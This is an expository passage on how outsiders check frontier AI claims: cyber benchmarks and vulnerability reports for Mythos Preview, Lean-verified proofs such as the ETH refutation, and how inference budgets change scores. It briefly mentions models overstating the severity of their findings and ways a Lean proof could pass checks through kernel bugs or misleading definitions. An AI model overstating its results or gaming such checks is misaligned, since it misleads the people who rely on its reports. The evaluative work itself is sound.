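Four of the seven models flagged the code every time, whether or not it had been repaired, so they did no better than a program that always answered "vulnerable". In the original test the models had also described the error correctly, which made their answers more useful than a warning alone. But someone who did not already know which version was flawed could not have relied on those answers. Fort accepted the criticism and argued that it showed why a model needs a system around it to catch its mistakes.

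The other objection was that AISLE had already done much of the search by choosing the function, since a real search begins with thousands of files. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested this in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw, as Anthropic had, with a simple request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries per file. None of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD file gave a complete answer, though one came close, and ten mentioned the right function but put a different problem first. On the FreeBSD file, two of the 40 runs gave a partly correct main answer.

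The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 identified all three elements of the flaw in one run and two of them in the other seven. Gemini missed the flaw eight times. DeepSeek R1 identified all three elements in one run but then labelled the code safe.

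Semgrep's test supports the objection to AISLE's method, but eight runs are too few to establish that a model can't find a flaw. A model that succeeded in 5% of runs would fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred runs. Anthropic had spent about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, spread over many files, and did not report how often Mythos Preview would find the flaw in eight runs on the file that contained it. Semgrep could not measure this without access to the model.

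The scaffold also made a large difference. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reviewed the code in chunks, following a standard procedure. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it three times. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, but neither fully reproduced two of Anthropic's other examples. Vidoc, like AISLE and Semgrep, is a security company.

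AISLE responded to the complaint about isolated functions by building a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model, then has the model review its findings several times. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that the scanner, tested with six models, detected the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the full file. It wrongly flagged the repaired version in only one of 18 runs, so repeated review had removed nearly all false alarms on that file. However, AISLE already knew about the flaw when it built the scanner and had tuned the prompts for memory errors.

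A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, is less open to that objection because it found new bugs. AISLE paid under $100 in model fees for all of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD. However, Fort's account also omits a total needed to calculate a success rate. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and AISLE looked closely at the top 30 or 40 and found that "a number of these" were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Fort does not claim that the scanner rediscovered the harder OpenBSD flaw.

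These tests are good evidence that public models could find some of what Mythos Preview found, especially with a good scaffold. They can't show how far ahead Mythos Preview was, since none of them included it.

AISLE's tests also mostly concerned finding vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's case for withholding the model rested more on its ability to build exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to assemble complete attacks worried them most. AISLE asked its models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but did not have them build and run an attack. Fort acknowledges that building complete attacks may require a model like Mythos Preview.

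flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* reports that, nine days before Anthropic's announcement, a security group used Opus 4.6 to build two working exploits for the same FreeBSD flaw in about four hours. FreeBSD had already published the flaw and its repair, so Opus 4.6 did not have to find it. But if the account is right, exploiting Anthropic's best-known example did not require Mythos Preview.

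### What organisations with access found

AISI published the first official outside test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level security exercises. No model could solve exercises at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI declined to conclude that the model could attack well-defended ones.

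The first test understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic's partners had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early results came from an internal checkpoint weaker than the version released to partners on 7 April. In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six completions of the first simulation. The second simulation is clearer evidence of a difference, because no model had completed it before.

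The public argument was confused because an early checkpoint and the one that partners used were both called Mythos Preview. Some critics said that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy. Epoch AI found that this was about right for the early checkpoint but wrong for the one that partners used.

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, got access to Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports results from a benchmark of web applications with known vulnerabilities, on which a model passes only if it demonstrates a working exploit. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. This is one of the few comparisons on the same tasks, and it supports Anthropic's claim that the new model was better at finding vulnerabilities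 as well as exploiting them.

XBOW's other results were less favourable. In judging whether commands were safe to run, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice, which is consistent with the May severity figures. It cost about five times as much per token as an Opus model. After adjusting for cost, it was no longer the best model on XBOW's benchmark, and SecurityWeek puts it behind GPT-5.5 on a fixed budget. Ziegler concludes that a model needs a system like XBOW's to test its findings on live websites. The experiments support this, but XBOW also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells such a system.

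The clearest evidence about exploits came from two new benchmarks. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known and repaired vulnerabilities in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full exploit. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and completed 21 full exploits, with occasional hints, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and completed two. Bollwerk's *ExploitBench* reports 18 full exploits for Mythos Preview, but either figure is far higher than GPT-5.5's.

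The lead was smaller on *ExploitGym*, which has 898 vulnerabilities in a wider range of software. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). That is about 30% more, whereas ExploitBench alone would suggest that Mythos Preview was ten times better at completing exploits.

Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks, so neither was fully independent of the company. The ExploitBench team included Mythos Preview in the benchmark under a collaboration agreement. Epoch AI found detailed public records of the other models' runs on ExploitBench, but none for Mythos Preview. Outsiders can therefore check GPT-5.5's result for scoring mistakes but have to trust Mythos Preview's.

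Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Developers reported some of the scores themselves, and Epoch AI could not confirm the details of XBOW's benchmark.

### Mozilla and cURL

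Software makers' records are a different kind of evidence about how well Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing the model. Anthropic reports that this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla knows its own code, so there is little reason to doubt that the vulnerabilities were real. But the comparison does not show how much of the increase was due to the model, because Mozilla may also have run more searches.

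The same uncertainty affects the industry's totals. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so spending on searches rose at the same time. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget was uncertain. It thought the model's main gains in finding vulnerabilities were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The May figures cast some doubt on the improvement in judging severity.

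Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of cURL, an open-source program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had a very different experience from Mozilla's. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that he accepted an offer of access and signed a contract, but never received access. Someone else ran the model on cURL's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, cURL's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

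The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg was pleased to have these, but called the excitement about Mythos Preview "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 or 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities.

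Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that he was judging from one program. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that many people responded by pointing out how thoroughly others had already checked cURL. If few vulnerabilities remained, even an excellent model would have found few. But Stenberg later announced a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity. Unless most of these entered the code after the scan, Mythos Preview missed many vulnerabilities. Stenberg also relied on a single scan run by someone else, which doesn't show what repeated searches would have found.

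By this time several organisations had commented on false alarms. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reports a false-alarm rate of about 30% in its work with Mythos Preview and two other models. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, based on more than 500 hours of testing, describes the findings as noisy. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, told Anthropic that the findings were not noisy.

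| Who checked | What they checked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Security firms and Anthropic | 1,752 findings rated high or critical | 9.4% |
| cURL's security team | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 3, plus one ordinary bug |
| Palo Alto Networks | Its own products, with three models | About 30%, falling as the models learned more about the code |
| Cloudflare | Its own systems, with 2,000 bugs found | Lower than for human testers, in its team's view |
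| Tenable | Source code | No rate; "noisy" |

These figures conflict less than they appear to, because the organisations used different code, scaffolds and definitions of a false alarm. They still show that the model has no single false-alarm rate. All of them also cover only findings that the model or its scaffold selected for reporting. No one has yet published the unfiltered rate that Schneier and Lie asked for.

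### Wider access to later models

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* explains that it shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, an upgrade to Mythos Preview that Anthropic kept for selected users. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. But the public release did not let outsiders test the disputed ability because, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* describes, Fable 5 has safeguards that restrict its use for cybersecurity. A poor result on a security task could reflect those safeguards rather than the underlying model's ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to give more vetted users access to Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline.

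By August customers could use Mythos inside Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, which made it possible to test for both false alarms and misses. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used four programs in which people had already identified 144 real vulnerabilities, all of a type that lets users reach someone else's data. *Precision* is the share of a model's reports that are real, and *recall* is the share of the real vulnerabilities it finds.

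| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, in Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 vulnerabilities and raised about five false alarms. Semgrep ranked it fifth for precision and fifteenth for recall among 17 configurations. GLM 5.2 found about three more vulnerabilities than Mythos, a lead that could easily be chance, though Semgrep emphasises that GLM 5.2 beat Mythos on both measures for $4.29 a run. Opus 5 found about 55 vulnerabilities, too large a difference to dismiss as chance.

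The result still does not show that the Mythos model is worse than Opus 5 at finding these vulnerabilities. Claude Security searches for many types of vulnerability at once, whereas Semgrep's benchmark counted only one. Semgrep also used an AI judge to score Mythos and a fixed matching rule to score the others. The scaffold mattered more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds, and in one of them it did worse than Mythos. The best scaffold was Semgrep's own product, which competes with Claude Security. Semgrep would have had to run Mythos with the same plain prompt as the other models to separate the model from its scaffold, but Anthropic did not offer it in that form.

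## Checking an output without access to the model

Outsiders can check a model's proof without running the model, as graders did with AI systems' answers to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to settle famous open problems. They published many of the proofs, and within days outsiders were checking them and writing shorter ones.

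### Answers that are easy to confirm

Some answers take far longer to find than to check. In 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, the solver gets a list of conditions on a set of on-off switches. Each condition names three switches and holds if at least one of them is in the required position. The solver must determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings, too many to try one by one. But if someone proposes a setting, a computer can check it almost instantly.

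In October 2026 an internal Claude model found an answer of this kind in cryptography. Many security systems rely on a few elliptic curves, a type of equation, from a US standard adopted in 2000. The curves derive from long numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied these seeds without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock.

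Such a generator always gives the same output from the same starting value, so anyone can run it from the right time and compare the output with the seed. Luck cannot explain a match, because a 160-bit seed has about 1.5 × 10^48 possible values. Someone who tried a trillion combinations of generator and starting time would have roughly a 1 in 10^36 chance of matching a given seed by accident.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Filippo Valsorda describes reproducing the model's result, three years after he announced a bounty for finding the origin of the seeds. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Valsorda's check confirms where the seeds came from, but it can't confirm Anthropic's statement that the model needed less than half an hour.

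### How Lean checks a proof

Most proofs can't be checked quickly, and expert readers can miss errors for a long time. László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious mistake in it (Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026). Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof.

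1. The author writes definitions in Lean's language, for example of a 3-SAT problem or of running time. Many come ready-made from Mathlib, a shared library.
2. The author uses these definitions to write the theorem as a formal statement.
3. The author, who may be a person or a model, writes the proof. Lean expands it into elementary steps and leaves nothing out as obvious.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and that the proof ends at exactly the formal statement.

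If the proof assistant's kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, so the reader doesn't have to trust the model or the company.

The reader still has to trust the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Such a bug could let a false proof through. The usual protection is to run the proof through several separately written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has also built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

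The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what the author says it means. A file could define the symbol 5 to mean the number four and then prove that 2 + 2 = 5. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six misleading files of roughly this kind. Automated checks caught three. The other three relied on misleading definitions and passed every check, including one by a separate kernel, so only a person who read the definitions would have noticed the problem.

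In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs a reader who knows the subject.

Buzzard also gives some evidence that the formal check is useful. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October came with Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

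### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. As Lance Fortnow states it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on problems with n variables. Hundreds of papers assumed ETH to show that other problems are hard.

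To refute the hypothesis, an algorithm's exponent has to grow more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each found an algorithm with a running time of

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O means "up to a constant factor". Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It therefore eventually falls below any c, and ETH is false.

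Outsiders can learn things about an output that its developer didn't report. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used only OpenAI's published paper to calculate that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a threshold OpenAI had not given. Any input that could fit in a computer's memory is below that threshold, so the refutation has no practical use so far.

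Both companies date the discovery to 16 October, and OpenAI had a Lean proof the next day. They announced their results on 26 October. By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. A month later Cook (2026) reported an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These proofs make the result easier for people to check. They are weaker evidence about how hard the discovery was, because O'Donnell and Kintali already knew ETH was false and could read how the models had refuted it.

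The two Lean proofs did not exactly match the papers. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The exponent divided by n still shrinks to zero, so this version also refutes ETH. Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with this weaker bound.

Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem, but AI models wrote the proof and "other instances of the same models" reviewed it, according to the company's paper as quoted by Novaknown. AI models also compared it with the printed version. Copies of one model may miss the same errors, so these checks are a poor substitute for an outside reader. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could check it. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' statements by hand, but he did not compare them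 with the papers.

The definitions of running time also differ. Both Lean proofs count steps on a simplified theoretical machine, while the papers refer to a model of an ordinary computer. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that such gaps arise because authors routinely skip the proof that a simple operation runs fast on a theoretical machine. The result is obvious, but formalising the proof can be very laborious.

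Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed out the gap on the day of the announcement and reported on 6 November that he had closed it for both proofs. Claude agents wrote the connecting proof, and a few steps are still in prose. The gap could hardly have changed the result about ETH, because standard machine models can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Such a slowdown multiplies the exponent in the running time by at most a constant, so an exponent that grows more slowly than any multiple of n will still do so.

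OpenAI also recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, to lead a human examination of the proof. They took no payment and warned that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". By 28 November they had published no verdict. Novaknown emphasizes this and concludes that no person has confirmed either company's proof. But the result also has two machine-checked proofs and shorter ones that experts can read. A misleading Lean definition would not cause a mistake in O'Donnell's argument, so a single error is very unlikely to undermine all of these proofs. The reviewers will probably contribute most by explaining the result.

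### Matrix multiplication and the Riemann hypothesis

Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers into a third. The standard method takes about n^3 operations for tables with n rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Anyone can confirm that his method works by multiplying out the brackets. Applying it repeatedly to larger tables lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later work lowered it to about 2.37.

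OpenAI's October release included a method that lowers the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25, or as close to it as desired. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), posted on Computational Complexity the next morning, lists it among the results with a Lean proof. Outside researchers have since proved the bound themselves. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier describes this proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

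The November result depends much more on formal checking. One good algorithm is enough to show that the exponent is at most 9/4, but the claim that it is no lower covers every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of, so no example or test run could confirm it. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, depends almost completely on Lean. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after running checks that correspond to Buzzard's four questions. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages,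 so nobody could have read one in that time.

People did have to read the formal statements, which take up only twenty-odd lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The line for the original hypothesis uses Mathlib's definition, which others had already examined closely. The release also proves a more general hypothesis, and its author wrote three new lines to state it. In two of those lines, replacing a strict inequality with a non-strict one would make the statement false. A definition that others wrote before the proof existed is safer than one that came with the proof, because nobody could have shaped it to make the theorem easier to prove.

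Outsiders can only check what a company publishes. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a mathematically rigorous theory. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI had completed the formal verification but decided, on the advice of outside physicists, not to release the model's output yet. Until it does, outsiders cannot check the proof, just as they cannot check a score on a private benchmark.

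### What the companies disclosed about the models

OpenAI's 722 papers covered 372 open problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was also publishing ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used, and statistics on how many problems it had tried. This is much more than it had disclosed about o3-preview's training. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI maths release* that the model was still unreleased.

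Fortnow reports that the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,720. Outsiders had wanted the same kind of figure, the total number of attempts, for Anthropic's software vulnerabilities. Without such a figure, readers have to rely on rumour. A month earlier, for example, theHigherGeometer (2026) had passed on an unconfirmed story that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get ten earlier solutions, a success rate of 2%.

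Even when the denominator is known, the 10% is hard to apply elsewhere because it depends on which problems OpenAI chose. A list with more easy problems would have given a higher figure. The 10% is the share of problems the model solved, so it doesn't measure how reliably the model solves any one of them. Measuring that would require running the model on the same problem many times.

The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive mode for customers. If the unsolved problems took as much computing on average, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 30 hours for each problem it solved. To estimate the cost, outsiders would also need to know how many tokens an hour of ChatGPT Pro uses.

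The companies' accounts of how much people helped vary widely.

| Work | Computing or time | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October papers | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result | For most results, one prompt to one agent |
| Anthropic's ETH algorithm | 14 million output tokens | "No human input" |
| Anthropic's bound on Riemann zeros, August | 31 million output tokens | A staff member who is not a mathematician asked it to try, then to try again |
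| Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, September | 11 days | "Largely" autonomous |
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Months | Repeated guidance from an expert |

The figure for most of OpenAI's results comes from *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), and the one for Fermat's theorem comes from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The Fermat proof tests a different ability from the others, because Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995 and Claude's task was to produce a version a computer could check.

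None of the internal models had a price. At the $168 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.2 Pro, Anthropic's two token counts would cost about $2,400 and $5,200. Using a different proxy price could easily change these figures tenfold, as it did for o3-preview.

The August result has the most detailed account. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model raised the proven share of zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, the staff member, had asked Claude to attempt the whole hypothesis. All 650 ideas it tried failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the resulting paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude wrote a Lean proof.

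Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model but decided that it should continue after 650 failures, when a customer might have given up. The 60 copies were also part of a scaffold, so the result doesn't show what one copy would have achieved alone.

Even when people add no mathematics, it can be unclear how much of an output is the model's work. Novaknown, citing *Science*, reports that OpenAI's first version of the ETH paper was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The model had found the refutation, but the team partly wrote the paper that outsiders read.

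### The inference from a verified output

Open problems have an advantage over ordinary benchmarks as evidence of ability because, as with undiscovered software vulnerabilities, the model can't have memorised the answer. People who had argued that no AI system could refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis or find the exponent of matrix multiplication could learn that they were wrong without access to the models.

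A single success shows that a model can solve a problem, but little about how often it would. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. OpenAI's 372 solved problems are stronger evidence, since so many successes can't be flukes, but they don't establish how likely the model was to solve any particular one.

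Outsiders can use Lean to confirm that Anthropic's algorithm refutes ETH, but they have to rely on the company for the claims that the model used 14 million tokens, that nobody helped it, and that it finished on 16 October. These claims may well be true, and a detailed, unflattering disclosure, such as OpenAI's low success rate, is more credible than a bare announcement. But the evidence for these claims is still the company's word, as it was for the training of o3-preview.

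The verified refutation of ETH therefore supports only the conclusion that each company's system refuted it at least once, with whatever scaffold, computing power and human help it had.

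## How the inference budget changes a score

An outsider on a small budget may fail to reproduce a real result because the model needed more tokens or attempts than the outsider could pay for. But a larger budget does not always help. On one medical benchmark, a budget hundreds of times the usual one added almost nothing to the score.

### Ways to spend more on one task

An evaluator can let a model work longer on a single attempt, which gives it time to try more approaches, run more code and check its results. The text of a long attempt eventually exceeds what the model can take in at once, so the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a summary.

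The evaluator can also let the model submit more than one answer per attempt. After each submission, the model can correct its answer or try something else, with its earlier work still available. Some evaluators tell the model whether each answer was right.

With parallel attempts, many copies of the model work on the same task independently. OpenAI ran 1,024 attempts per puzzle for o3-preview. One answer must then be chosen. A vote, which o3-preview may have used, picks the most common answer. A checking model can pick the most convincing one, but it also makes mistakes. An evaluator with an answer key can instead count the task as solved if any attempt got it right.

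### What pass@N measures

*Pass@N* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts, so it is the score with an answer key. Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular task in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N, and

pass@N = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will usually fail when given only one. With 32 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^32, or about 48%. If its chance on each attempt is 0, more attempts don't help.

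Two models with the same score on one attempt can gain very different amounts from more attempts. Suppose both score 30%. One always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, so its pass@32, the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts, is also 30%. The other has a 30% chance on every task, and its pass@32 is over 99.9%.

A user who can't recognise the right answer gets much less than pass@N suggests. On the task with p = 2%, a set of 32 answers includes a right one 48% of the time, but a user who picks one at random has only a 2% chance of getting it right. Choosing the most common answer would not help much, because the right answer turns up 0.64 times on average and loses to any wrong answer that turns up more often. Pass@N is realistic when success is easy to recognise, as with a proof in Lean, a program with good tests, or an attack that either gains access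 or doesn't.

Some customers care instead about the share of tasks that a model solves every time. Performance on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when a task counts only if the agent succeeds in all eight runs, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of test data. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would pass all eight runs less than 2% of the time, so this agent must solve some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

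### The AISI experiments

In June 2026 McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured how scores rise with much larger budgets than evaluators normally use. They ran the six Opus and GPT-5 models on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, TerminalBench (command-line tasks), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) and HealthBench (medical advice, which another model grades against doctors' criteria). They added AISI's existing results on two security tests: a suite of 71 short hacking exercises, and The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview.

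On the five main benchmarks, each model had five attempts per task without feedback and five with it. Without feedback, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. With feedback, the message showed whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software ended an attempt if three or more submissions in a row were essentially the same. The researchers dropped the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could have tried every option.

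They summarised the results in a cumulative curve. For any number of tokens t, it gives the share of attempts that had produced a right answer by then:

S(t) = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here n is the number of attempts, and sᵢ is 1 if attempt i ever produced a right answer and 0 otherwise. κᵢ is the number of tokens attempt i had used when it first produced a right answer, and the last term is 1 if κᵢ is at most t and 0 otherwise. For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, sᵢ is the attempt's best score instead of 1.

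The curve can never fall, because a later wrong answer does not cancel an earlier right one. So even in the condition without feedback, the scoring relies on an answer key that the model does not have. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall, because models that found a correct fix kept it. A small pilot suggested that a checking model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

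To decide whether a curve had levelled off, they looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A curve counts as having levelled off if, at its current rate, a tenfold increase in the inference budget would add less than 1 point, which in practice means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This threshold is too fine for FrontierMath, on which each model had only 60 attempts per condition. A single attempt that succeeded in the second half of the budget would add 1.7 points, so the curve would count as still rising.

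The table gives the average gain in score when the budget rises from the largest in common use to the one AISI tested, with the spread between models. To put all five benchmarks on the same scale, the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget (the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
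|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens making almost no difference, since a budget 625 times the usual one added a third of a point. SWE-Bench Pro scores are also nearly flat, but only above 16 million tokens. Some published SWE-Bench Pro tests stop at 50 turns, which the researchers convert to about 470,000 tokens. An outsider who stops there may miss gains that the table doesn't include.

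All ten models that took the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five that attempted The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. AISI's scores on these tests are therefore minimum estimates of what the models can do.

The number of submissions allowed can affect a score more than the number of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose by 14.4 points on average between a model's first submission and its best, with most of that gain coming within three or four submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rise was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. A developer that counts a problem as solved if any submission is correct could report a much higher score than an outside researcher who allows only one submission, even if both allow the same number of tokens.

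The choice between one long attempt and several short ones can also change a score. The researchers divided the full budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, while FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro gained about three points each. Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

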